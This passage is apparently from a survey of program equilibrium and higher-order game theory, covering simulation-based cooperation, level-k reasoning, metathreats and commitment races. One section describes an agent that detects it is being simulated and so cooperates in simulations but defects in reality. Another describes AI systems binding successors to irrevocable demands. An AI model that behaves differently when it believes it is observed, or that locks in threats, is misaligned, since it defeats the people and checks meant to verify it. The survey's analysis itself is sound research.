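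The theorem requires more coordination than Oesterheld's original program did. The players must use the same list and the same ε, and their policies must punish anyone who uses private random numbers, which the others cannot predict. Filan asked how fragile this is, and Oesterheld answered that programs with slightly different values of ε still halt but no longer correspond to a single repeated game.

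### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a common list, each program uses its own numbers for the simulations, so one program may observe a defection and punish it in the real game while another observes only cooperation. Players can then profit from defecting occasionally.

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns $4, player 2 can cheat with probability *q* and get

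(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*),

ignoring ε. The first factor is the probability that the simulation looks honest, and the second is player 2's average payoff when the money arrives. Cheating a quarter of the time gives $2.25, compared with $2 for honesty. But if player 1 runs the program twice with independent random numbers and requires both results to be honest, player 2 gets (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is highest when *q* is 0. Two simulations cause no endless recursion here because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anyone.

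Extra simulations do not always help. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. Pirate 1 can defect and take 14. The other two can force a split of 9 each by both hiring a lawyer, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a single random number so that the others learn nothing more by looking at more rounds. Each of the others then detects this with probability at most 3/4, independently, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages 10.75. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

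Cooper and colleagues prove that programs cannot fully cooperate in these games if they use one another's code only by running it, have no shared randomness, and cannot punish by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can achieve full cooperation in the same games. Exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve without shared randomness is still an open question.

Cooper and colleagues give a nearly complete answer for their own programs. An outcome can be an equilibrium only if no player gains by deviating with some probability *q* when each of the others independently switches to punishment with the same probability. The Prisoner's Dilemma easily meets this condition because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, so it doesn't matter whether the punishments coincide with the defection. They prove a folk theorem for all games with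 payoffs of this form. The theorem covers the game in which player 1 had to identify the first defector, where full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

### Simulations that both players watch

The players could also watch one simulation together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a device that simulates two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to the real agents before they choose.

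A single simulation does not lead the agents to cooperate. Agents who have seen the display know that they are real and that their choices can no longer affect each other, so they defect. The simulated agents therefore cannot help their real counterparts by cooperating.

This changes if the simulated agents can use the device too. Each time agents use it, the device runs a further simulation with probability *p* and otherwise runs none. The agents in the deepest simulation act without seeing anything. Agents at each level above see what happened in the levels below them, so the real agents see the whole sequence before they choose. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs.

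The deepest simulation corresponds to round one of a repeated game, and the real choice to the last round. The real choice is in round *t* with probability *p*ᵗ⁻¹(1 − *p*). In an infinitely repeated game with discount factor *p*, the payoff from round *t* has exactly this weight in a player's average payoff. Any set of policies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, and the two games have the same equilibria. The equivalence holds for any number of players, and it means that the folk theorem also applies to the simulation game.

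It also allows the unfair equilibria. For example, one agent could demand to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to matter less in practice, since players would have to agree to use the device and would agree only if they expected to gain.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations causes the same problem as a known last round in a repeated game. Suppose *p* is 0.8 but the device never runs more than three simulations. Agents who see three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Cooperation then unravels down to the deepest level.

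An agent in this situation knows how many simulations it has seen, but not how many levels there are above it. The probability that there are *n* is *pⁿ*(1 − *p*), which is also the probability that the repeated game will last exactly *n* more rounds. With *p* = 0.99, an agent has a 1 percent chance of being real. Defecting gains a point if the agent is real, but if it is simulated, its defection can cause the real agents to punish its counterpart. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own position in such puzzles, but most of the proposed rules give the same answer here, because no two agents in the sequence have seen the same number of simulations when they choose.

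### Paying to simulate

In practice, often only one side can run the other's code, and doing so costs something. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company gains $150,000, including all of her savings. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI, then trust it only if it would cooperate.

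| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks away in every equilibrium. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which the company has the AI defect 7 percent of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Trusting and simulating then both give her $16,250 on average. The company averages $25,000 whether the AI cooperates or defects, since defection pays $150,000 the one time in six that Alice trusts blindly. Both are better off than if Alice had walked away, though walking away is still an equilibrium too.

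If the price fell to $1,000, the AI would defect 1 percent of the time, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because her probability has to keep the company indifferent and the company's payoffs haven't changed. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

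In other games, simulation can harm either player or both. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can only help the simulator. The simulator can also lose, as in this game:

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going left is dominant for Column, so Row goes down and gets 2. But if Row is certain to simulate Column and respond to the result, Column does better by going right. Row then goes up and gets only 1, while Column gets 2 instead of 1. Similarly, in Chicken, a driver who is certain to simulate the other swerves and gets 1, while the other goes straight and gets 3.

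Cheap simulation hurts both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people could start a successful business, and one would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner would go to jail for a wrong guess, so he wouldn't try. But if he could simulate her cheaply, he would learn the password and take the money. She would expect this and refuse to start the business. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which both players benefit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. They prove that no efficient method can determine in general whether simulation will help, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

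### Unconditional cooperators, computing costs and detection

The grounded program cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault in FairBot and designed PrudentBot to correct it. Filan raised the same objection with Oesterheld, noting that the world contains many more inanimate objects than agents and that some people submit naive programs to programming tournaments.

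Oesterheld replied that it depends on where the opponent came from, because an apparently naive cooperator may be part of a scheme. For example, a player might choose at random from a hierarchy of programs. The lowest always cooperates, and each of the others cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program one level below it. An opponent that defects against the lowest program gains a point but loses at least a point against the next program up, which then defects against it. Oesterheld would worry about such schemes when facing an author who knows the subject, but in a tournament he would mostly try to exploit the naive entries.

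It is also hard to test whether an opponent would tolerate defection. A player using tit for tat in a repeated game can defect once and see what happens. A program that acts only once would have to simulate its opponent against a version of itself that defects, and it isn't clear what that version should be. PrudentBot instead checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, but the opponent might treat DefectBot differently from a defecting version of PrudentBot.

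The computation required limits how small ε can be. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers a defector's payoff from 1.02 to 1.0002, but raises the average number of runs from 100 to 10,000. If each run involves a large neural network, the extra computation could outweigh the benefit. By contrast, two proof-based programs need to find only one proof. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler, the software that prepares code to run, could sometimes detect that the simulations would only pass the same action up the chain, and skip them.

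The most serious practical problem is that an agent might notice it is being simulated. An agent that cooperated in simulations and defected in reality would get a payoff of 3 from a grounded program every time. This can't happen in the program games, because a simulated program receives the same kind of input as a real one. Whether other agents can tell the difference depends largely on their surroundings. Kovarik and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob each authorising a trusted third party to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. They submit programs that read a list of simulated donations and output an amount. If the third party's computer is secure, neither program can tell which run decides the real donation. But if the programs had to make the payments through online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems to run the simulations.

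The simulator must also verify that it is running the right agent. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side could supply fake code or change its code after sharing it, and might not want to reveal trade secrets.

### Whether simulators and provers cooperate

Programmers who work independently might choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that the grounded program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate. Let *A* be the statement "the grounded program cooperates with FairBot":

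1. If *A* has a proof, FairBot cooperates, because that is its rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, *A* is true, because the grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if *A* has a proof, *A* is true. By Löb's theorem, *A* has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues introduced another proof-based program, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the grounded program, this follows from the reasoning in the second line, without Löb's theorem.

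The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It would therefore defect against the grounded program, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least *θ*. This version cooperates with the grounded program if *θ* is at most 1 − ε.

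With that change, all four programs cooperate with one another, and every pairing is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. The limit on ε is 2/3 with Oesterheld's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector) and 1/2 with the standard payoffs. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself isn't compatible with any of the four. Oesterheld's proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length, which matter especially for PrudentBot.

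## Recursive best responses and the order at which each player reasons

A player who cannot read or run an opponent's program may still be able to predict how the opponent thinks. "I think that you think that I think" can describe two different calculations. A player can predict the other's action and choose the best reply to it, or predict the other's policy and work out how that policy would react to each possible choice. The second calculation can lead to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but the first never does, however many layers it has.

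### Guessing what others will guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), each person in a group of 15 to 18 chose a number from 0 to 100. In some sessions, the person closest to two thirds of the average won 20 German marks. *Level-k* models describe how players might reason in such a game. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and chooses 50 on average. A level-1 player expects an average of 50, so chooses two thirds of that, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and chooses 22.2. At level *n* the choice is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows.

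Zero is also the only Nash equilibrium. If the highest number anyone might choose were above 0, two thirds of the average would be below that number, and whoever chose it would do better with a smaller one.

Nobody in these sessions chose 0. The average was 36.7, and almost half the choices were close to 33 or 22. No more than about a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a level-2 player would have come much closer to winning than someone playing the equilibrium choice of 0. The groups played four rounds and their numbers fell each time, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps when Nagel measured each round's choices from the previous round's average. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveyed experiments on many other games and found that most people reason one to three steps when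 a game is new to them.

Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, where 72 people at the University of Virginia played the game and chose 36.6 on average. To see how the players reasoned, they put them in teams of two and let each player send their teammate one message arguing for a choice. Eleven players showed no strategic reasoning, and their choices averaged 49.8. Another 35 revealed in their messages what they expected such players to choose, which averaged 57.6. With so few players, the difference between the two averages was not statistically significant.

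In another game, the players' expectations were further off. Ten boxes in a row contain the numbers 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, and then 20 at the right-hand end. Each player gets the number in the box they choose, plus 20 if that box is immediately to the left of their opponent's. If level 0 takes the 20, level 1 takes the 11 next to it and gets 31. Level 2 takes the 12, and a player would have to reach level 9 to take the 19. Yet most people choose 19 or 20. Goeree and colleagues, who designed this version in 2018, thought this was because players make errors and expect others to make them. Wang and colleagues found another possible reason, which is that level 0 players often don't take the 20. Of the 31 players they classed as level 0, only 12 chose 20 and eight chose 19. The other players' beliefs about level 0 did not match this behaviour either. We can therefore infer a player's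 level from their choice only if we know what they expect level 0 to choose.

### Why no level cooperates

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice of level-0 behavior hardly matters. Against an opponent who picks at random, cooperating earns 1 on average and defecting earns 2, so a level-1 player defects. A level-2 player expects defection and defects too. As Crawford and colleagues note, players above level 0 never choose a strictly dominated action, because each best-responds to some belief about the opponent. Only a level-0 player, who picks at random, could cooperate.

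Artificial agents that reason this way have the same limitation. In *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) built level-k reasoning into agents that learn by trial and error, so they could cope with opponents who do not play an equilibrium. They proved that if the agents do not randomise, all higher levels stay at a Nash equilibrium once one level reaches it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents therefore both defect from the first levels on.

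In Chicken, if level 0 swerves, level 1 goes straight, level 2 swerves, and so on, alternating at each level. A level 1 driver and a level 2 driver therefore avoid a crash, but two level 1 drivers collide. Crawford and colleagues use differences in level to explain why people deciding whether to enter a market coordinate better than they would in the equilibrium where everyone randomises in the same way.

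A level-2 driver swerves because it treats the level-1 driver's action as fixed. If the level-1 driver could see the other car coming and respond to it, swerving would be a mistake.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Level-k players are certain about one another's levels. In a more general model, an agent can be unsure what the other believes and learn about it over time. This model builds on the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the whole state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and revises these probabilities after every observation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended the POMDP to the *interactive POMDP*, in which the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agents, including their beliefs.

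In their main example, two agents face two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. An agent gets a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's location 85 percent of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next turn. Each agent can hear, with 90 percent accuracy, whether the other has opened a door.

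After one growl from the left, an agent on its own is 85 percent sure that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door would then earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so listening again is better. After a second growl from the left, the agent is about 97 percent sure, and opening the right-hand door would earn about 6.7 on average.

Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 reasons like this. Agent 2 hears the same answer twice in a row with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so agent 1 should expect about a three-quarters chance that agent 2 will open a door on the third turn. If that happens, everything agent 1 has heard so far becomes useless.

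Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build such beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the tiger and treats the effects of the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the tiger and about the other agent's level-0 beliefs, and a level-2 agent has beliefs about the tiger and about the other's level-1 beliefs. After each turn, the agent uses each of its models of the other to predict what the other did, and compares these predictions with what it heard. It must also consider everything the other might have heard, and revise the beliefs it attributes to the other accordingly.

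This takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers up to *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *Mˡ* ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Even a single POMDP with a finite number of turns is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory polynomial in the problem's size. With no limit on the number of turns, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can always solve it. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the running time to a polynomial by assuming that the other agent sees the whole state, which overstates what that agent knows.

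An agent that stops at a finite level is also vulnerable to opponents that reason more deeply, because it models only simpler ones. An agent with no such limit would have to model the other's model of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a partial defence. An agent may notice that its opponent's behaviour fits none of its models, even if it cannot tell why. It can then stop relying on those models and protect itself, for example by quitting the game even though this appears to lower its payoff. A deeper opponent could learn to exploit this reaction.

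Interactive POMDPs also assume that agents cannot observe one another's models directly, and can change them only through events that the other agent observes. An agent can infer another's policy from its behaviour, but its own choice of policy has no immediate effect on what the other does, so in a single Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous moves, it would defect whatever it believed about the other agent.

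### Responding to a way of responding

Alex Appel's forum post *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* starts from the opposite assumption, that players can read each other's minds. Appel points out that it may be easier to know how someone decides than what they will decide, since the first requires only having their source code and the second requires running it.

Let *A*₀ and *B*₀ be the two players' sets of actions, and let *X* → *Y* be the set of functions from *X* to *Y*. Appel's ladder for player A is as follows, and swapping the letters gives player B's.

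| Level | Player A's policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An action in *A*₀ | Go straight. |
| 1 | *B*₀ → *A*₀ | Do the opposite of the other driver. |
| 2 | *B*₁ → *A*₀ | Go straight if the other driver would respond by swerving. |
| 3 | *B*₂ → *A*₁ | Adopt the matching policy if that would lead the other player to cooperate. |
| 4 | *B*₃ → *A*₂ | Choose actions in a way that gives others no reason to make threats. |

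From level 2 upwards, *A*ₙ₊₂ = *B*ₙ₊₁ → *A*ₙ, so a policy takes the opponent's policy from one level below and returns one of the same player's policies from two levels below. Howard's metagame has the same form, since player 1's sixteen plans are the level-2 responses to player 2's four level-1 policies.

Suppose player A is at level 3 and player B at level 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B's policy is to choose the best action given how A will respond. A reads this policy and adopts the level 1 policy of matching B's action. B reads A's new policy and cooperates, so A cooperates too. Each step replaces one player's policy with a lower-level one, so when the players are one level apart, the process always ends in a pair of actions.

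Level 3 also includes threats. Appel adds a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a nuclear strike, which leads to by far the worst outcome for both players. A level-3 player could look for an opponent who gives in to threats, and commit to firing if that opponent defects and to defecting if the opponent cooperates. An opponent who picks the best available action would cooperate and get 0. A level-4 player anticipates this and adopts a way of choosing actions that doesn't give in, so the other player has no reason to make the threat. Appel thinks people can reach this level quite naturally when thinking about such games.

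### Chicken at orders 0, 1 and 2

Nisan's forum post *My take on higher-order game theory* (2021) reformulates these ideas and calls the levels *orders*. An agent's order is the number of layers of response to another's response that its policy contains. Nisan assumes that agents have accurate beliefs about each other, whether from experience or from reading code.

In Chicken, a driver at order 0 makes no prediction and picks the action with the best worst case. Swerving guarantees 1 and going straight guarantees nothing, so this driver swerves. A driver at order 1 predicts the other's action and does the opposite. Against the driver at order 0, that means going straight, which earns 3.

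A second-order driver knows that the opponent will respond in this way. It gets 1 if it swerves, because the opponent then goes straight, and 3 if it goes straight, because the opponent then swerves. It therefore goes straight, whereas a level-2 driver in the level-k model swerves. Both expect the same kind of opponent, but the level-2 driver responds to the opponent's predicted move, while the second-order driver influences that move.

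### An agent that cooperates 51 percent as often

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents at orders 0 and 1 defect. A second-order agent may cooperate if this makes its opponent more likely to do so. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates with probability *p* against an opponent who cooperates with probability *q* gets

1 + 2*q* − *p*.

A player loses *p* points by cooperating and gains two points for each unit of *q*, the opponent's probability of cooperating. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if it raises *q* by more than *p*/2.

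A third-order agent can take advantage of this. In Nisan's example, it commits to cooperating 51 percent as often as its opponent, so *q* = 0.51*p*. The second-order opponent's payoff is then

1 + 2(0.51*p*) − *p* = 1 + 0.02*p*.

This is highest when *p* = 1, so the opponent always cooperates and gets 1.02. The third-order agent cooperates 51 percent of the time and gets 2 + 0.49 = 2.49. It cooperates just often enough to make full cooperation slightly better for the opponent than defection, and keeps the rest of the gain for itself.

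The outcome is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. But it is far from equal. With a share of 80 percent instead of 51, the opponent would get 1.6 and the third-order agent 2.2.

The scheme works only against an opponent who reasons at a lower order. If each player tries to cooperate 51 percent as often as the other, then *p* = 0.51*q* and *q* = 0.51*p*. The only solution is *p* = *q* = 0, so both always defect and get a payoff of 1.

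### Players at the same order

Appel regards this as the main problem with the ladder. The ladder assumes that one player can predict the other without being predicted, so one leads and the other follows. If both players are at level 2, each expects to read a level-1 policy but finds a level-2 policy. Appel considered giving each player both a level-*n*+2 policy and a level-*n*+1 policy. The players could then work down to actions in two ways, depending on who leads, and the results might differ. An agent could also try to find out its opponent's level and reason one level higher, but two agents doing this to each other would never finish.

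With three players, having one reason at a higher level than the others isn't enough, because once that player has settled on a policy, the other two still face each other at the same level.

In Chicken, a driver who optimises one level above the other always commits to going straight. If two identical drivers both do this, they crash, and trying to commit first leads to commitment races.

Nisan handles players of equal order by looking for a *fixed point*, a pair of policies that stay the same when each player responds to the other. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is a fixed point, because the loser would switch. But if each player shows heads with probability 1/2, neither has a reason to change. Two first-order agents who best-respond to each other's probabilities therefore reach a Nash equilibrium.

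For higher orders, let Δ*A*ₙ be the set of probability distributions over *n*th-order agents. Nisan defines an agent of order *n*+1 as a function

*a*ₙ₊₁: Δ*A*ₙ → Δ*A*ₙ,

which takes beliefs about the opponent at order *n* and returns a distribution over its own successors at order *n*. When two agents of order *n*+1 meet, we look for distributions *c* and *d* such that

*c* = *a*ₙ₊₁(*d*) and *d* = *b*ₙ₊₁(*c*).

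We then draw a successor for each player from these distributions and repeat the procedure one order down, until only actions remain.

There can be more than one fixed point. Two first-order drivers in Chicken have three fixed points, and player 1 gets 3 in one, 1 in another and 1.5 in the third. Nisan evaluates an agent by its worst fixed point, so player 1 can count on only 1.

Much of this is a sketch. Nisan lists a Pareto-optimal outcome as the result for two second-order agents, but also says that the obvious second-order optimiser reaches only a Nash equilibrium against a copy of itself. Nisan says a different second-order agent does better, but doesn't construct it. Nisan also expects the hierarchy to end in an infinite-order agent that can respond to opponents of its own kind, but had not worked out the mathematics. Higher-order agents have to calculate fixed points themselves, and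 it isn't clear that they can do so in the continuous way the definitions require.

### Metathreats

Nisan's version builds on an earlier way to handle equals from Vanessa Kosoy's *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015), which aimed to remove some of the bad equilibria of program games. Suppose both players submit the program "if our texts are identical, cooperate with probability 0.1; otherwise, defect". This is a program equilibrium, although each player gets only 1.1. Kosoy described it as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to punish anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability 0.1, the second is to punish anyone who doesn't make the first threat, and so on. If the tower stopped at a finite height, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, and the rest would collapse.

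The *metathreat hierarchy* imposes such a limit. At level 0 the players choose actions. A level-1 policy maps the opponent's action and some coin flips to an action. A level-2 policy maps the opponent's level-1 policy to a level-1 policy, and higher levels continue in the same way. Both players are always at the same level.

We can find the result of two level-1 policies by starting with any pair of actions and repeatedly replacing both actions with each policy's reply to the other player's current action. The sequence of pairs is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its *stationary distribution* gives each pair of actions a probability that stays the same after another step, and each player's payoff is the average over this distribution.

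Two players who copy each other would have many stationary distributions, because they could stay at mutual cooperation or at mutual defection. Kosoy therefore requires every policy to have some action that it returns with positive probability whatever the opponent does. The chain can then reach one particular pair of actions in a single step from any starting point. The stationary distribution is therefore unique, by standard results on Markov chains.

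For example, suppose both players always cooperate in reply to cooperation and cooperate with a small probability ε in reply to defection. With *m* coin flips, ε can be as small as 2⁻ᵐ. Once the chain reaches mutual cooperation, it stays there. From mutual defection, each player cooperates with probability ε at each step. If only one player cooperates, the chain moves to mutual cooperation with probability ε at the next step. The chain therefore reaches mutual cooperation eventually, so the stationary distribution puts all its weight there and each player gets 2.

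If a deviating player cooperates a fraction *x* of the time, the opponent cooperates a fraction *x* + ε(1 − *x*) of the time. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates equally often against such a player, so the payoffs are the same and neither player gains by deviating if ε is at most 1/2.

Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium at level 1. To exclude this equilibrium, Kosoy gives every policy a probability proportional to *e*^(*u*/*T*), where *u* is its expected payoff and *T* is a "temperature", and then lowers *T* towards 0. Mistakes remain possible while *T* is above 0, but those that lose a lot of payoff become much rarer than those that lose little. This rules out unconditional defection because another policy does just as well against defectors and better against some other opponents.

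Kosoy shows that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind at every level. Kosoy also conjectures ("We believe") that mutual cooperation is the only one at level 1 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though this depends on the payoffs. In a reply to Stuart Armstrong, Kosoy explained that the cooperative policies stop being an equilibrium if mutual cooperation gives each player less than the average of the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone. With the standard payoffs, mutual cooperation gives 2 and the average is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the condition for cooperation holds. If a lone defector got 5, the average would be 2.5 and both players would want to cooperate less often.

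Kosoy left open whether the equilibria stop changing at high levels and whether they are Pareto-optimal there. Appel later wrote that fairly little was known about the hierarchy beyond its main advantages, which are that it handles equals and extends easily to more than two players. The forum post *Infra-Bayesian haggling* still describes the theorems about proof-based programs as the strongest results on this kind of cooperation, though they concern agents designed for specific games rather than general reasoners that come to cooperate on their own.

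## Races to commit and the choice among many equilibria

A driver in Chicken who reasons one order above the other commits to going straight and wins. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up an option can be an advantage. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe they will pay at most $16,000. Merely saying so is unconvincing, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than it is worth to them. If the seller sees the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not sell, the buyer gets the house at that price. Schelling also saw the danger that both sides would take positions they could not retreat from.

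### Committing before looking

In Chicken, suppose player 1 locks the steering wheel and player 2 sees it. Player 2 can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so player 2 swerves and player 1 gets 3. Player 2 could have done the same thing first. If both lock their wheels before either looks, they crash and get 0 each.

This risk need not stop them. Suppose each driver either commits to going straight at once or waits and looks. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has committed. If both wait, they play ordinary Chicken, and in its mixed equilibrium each expects 1.5. When the other driver commits with probability *c*, the expected payoffs are

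committing: 3(1 − *c*)
waiting: *c* + 1.5(1 − *c*).

Committing is better if *c* is below 0.6. In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same probability, each therefore commits 60 percent of the time. They crash in 40 percent of games, compared with 25 percent in ordinary Chicken, and each expects a payoff of 1.2 instead of 1.5. Both would be better off if neither could commit. But if only one driver gave up the ability, the other would always commit, and the driver who gave it up would get only 1.

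*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a general danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment, which creates a *commitment race*.

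The order of commitments depends on what each agent knows when it decides, including anything it has worked out by thinking about the other, rather than on clock time. A driver who committed yesterday has gained nothing if the other driver commits today without having found out.

A player who will find out about the other's commitment can therefore be worse off than one who won't, even though the information is useful once the commitment exists. This happened to the driver who was certain to simulate the other. If player 2 cannot find out about player 1's commitment, it cannot affect what player 2 does, so player 1 has less reason to make it. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least.

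### Two programs that insist on different outcomes

Programs that read each other can make conditional commitments, which seem safer than unconditional ones, such as locking the steering wheel in a game of Chicken. However, the folk theorem for programs implies that there can be many equilibria, and the players have to pick the same one.

In Chicken, suppose player 1 wants both drivers to swerve, for 2 each. Player 2 wants player 1 always to swerve while player 2 goes straight half the time, which would give player 1 an average of 1.5 and player 2 an average of 2.5. Each submits a program that plays its part in the preferred plan if the other program contains the same plan, and otherwise goes straight. The choice of plans is itself a game:

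| | Player 2 submits the equal plan | Player 2 submits the unequal plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits the equal plan** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 submits the unequal plan** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 2.5 |

Both matching pairs are program equilibria. But if each player submits their own favourite, each program punishes the other for deviating and they crash. Player 1 would have preferred even the unequal plan to a crash. Player 1 could submit a more flexible program that accepts either plan, but player 2 would then have no reason to submit the equal one.

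DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how sensible beliefs can lead to such a failure. Their example is about scheduling a meeting, but it also works in Chicken. Suppose a program swerves if the other program's text is "always go straight", and goes straight against everything else. This program is tough, but it avoids a crash with an opponent that never swerves. If you think your opponent will submit it with probability *b*, and "always go straight" otherwise, then submitting "always go straight" is worth 3*b* to you, and no other program is worth more than 1. You should therefore submit "always go straight" if *b* is above 1/3. If your opponent thinks the same about you, you both submit it and both get 0.

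Letting players revoke their commitments may not prevent conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. They could instead promise to drop the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But a system that expects its rival to back down has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment it cannot revoke. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the related point that transparency helps agents verify cooperative commitments but also makes aggressive ones more credible, and so more attractive.

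### Refusing to give way

An *updateless* agent chooses its policy using its initial beliefs and keeps to it whatever it later learns. It can still use new information, but only as that policy specifies. In Chicken, it might decide to go straight even against a driver who has already committed to going straight. A driver who knew this beforehand would gain nothing by committing.

But the policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If *b* is now the probability that the other driver will find out and yield, going straight regardless is worth 3*b*, while a driver whom others know to be yielding can expect 1. Any driver who starts with *b* above 1/3 will therefore refuse to yield, and two such drivers will crash. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which agents have a strong incentive to do as early as possible. An agent that adopts this policy to protect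 itself against other agents' commitments therefore joins the race to commit.

*Open-minded updatelessness* addresses commitments that an agent makes before it has conceived of some relevant possibility. An agent that later becomes aware of the possibility revises its initial beliefs to include it and re-evaluates its plan. This could free the agent from a foolish early commitment, but it doesn't ensure that two agents start with compatible beliefs.

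A milder policy is to punish a threat just enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose a driver who considers a payoff of 2 each fair meets one who has committed to going straight. If the first driver goes straight with probability slightly above 1/3, the committed driver averages slightly less than 3 × 2/3 = 2, the payoff it would have received if both had swerved. The punishment also hurts the first driver, who averages about 0.67 instead of the 1 available from swerving.

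Proportionate punishment deters only opponents who take it into account before committing. An opponent who uses the same policy with a different idea of fairness will not respond to it either. Still, it limits the damage from small disagreements. If someone demands $6 out of $10 and you consider $5 fair, you can refuse with probability slightly above 1/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, and the two of you still reach a deal about five times in six.

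### Agreeing on what is fair

The drivers could avoid this by tossing a coin to decide who goes straight. Each would get an average payoff of 2, and neither would want to ignore the result, because following it is a best response if the other driver does too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why the drivers might refuse. If each expects to go straight while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 3 without the coin and sees the agreement as a loss. A driver who does not expect this still has a reason to claim it, to get a better deal.

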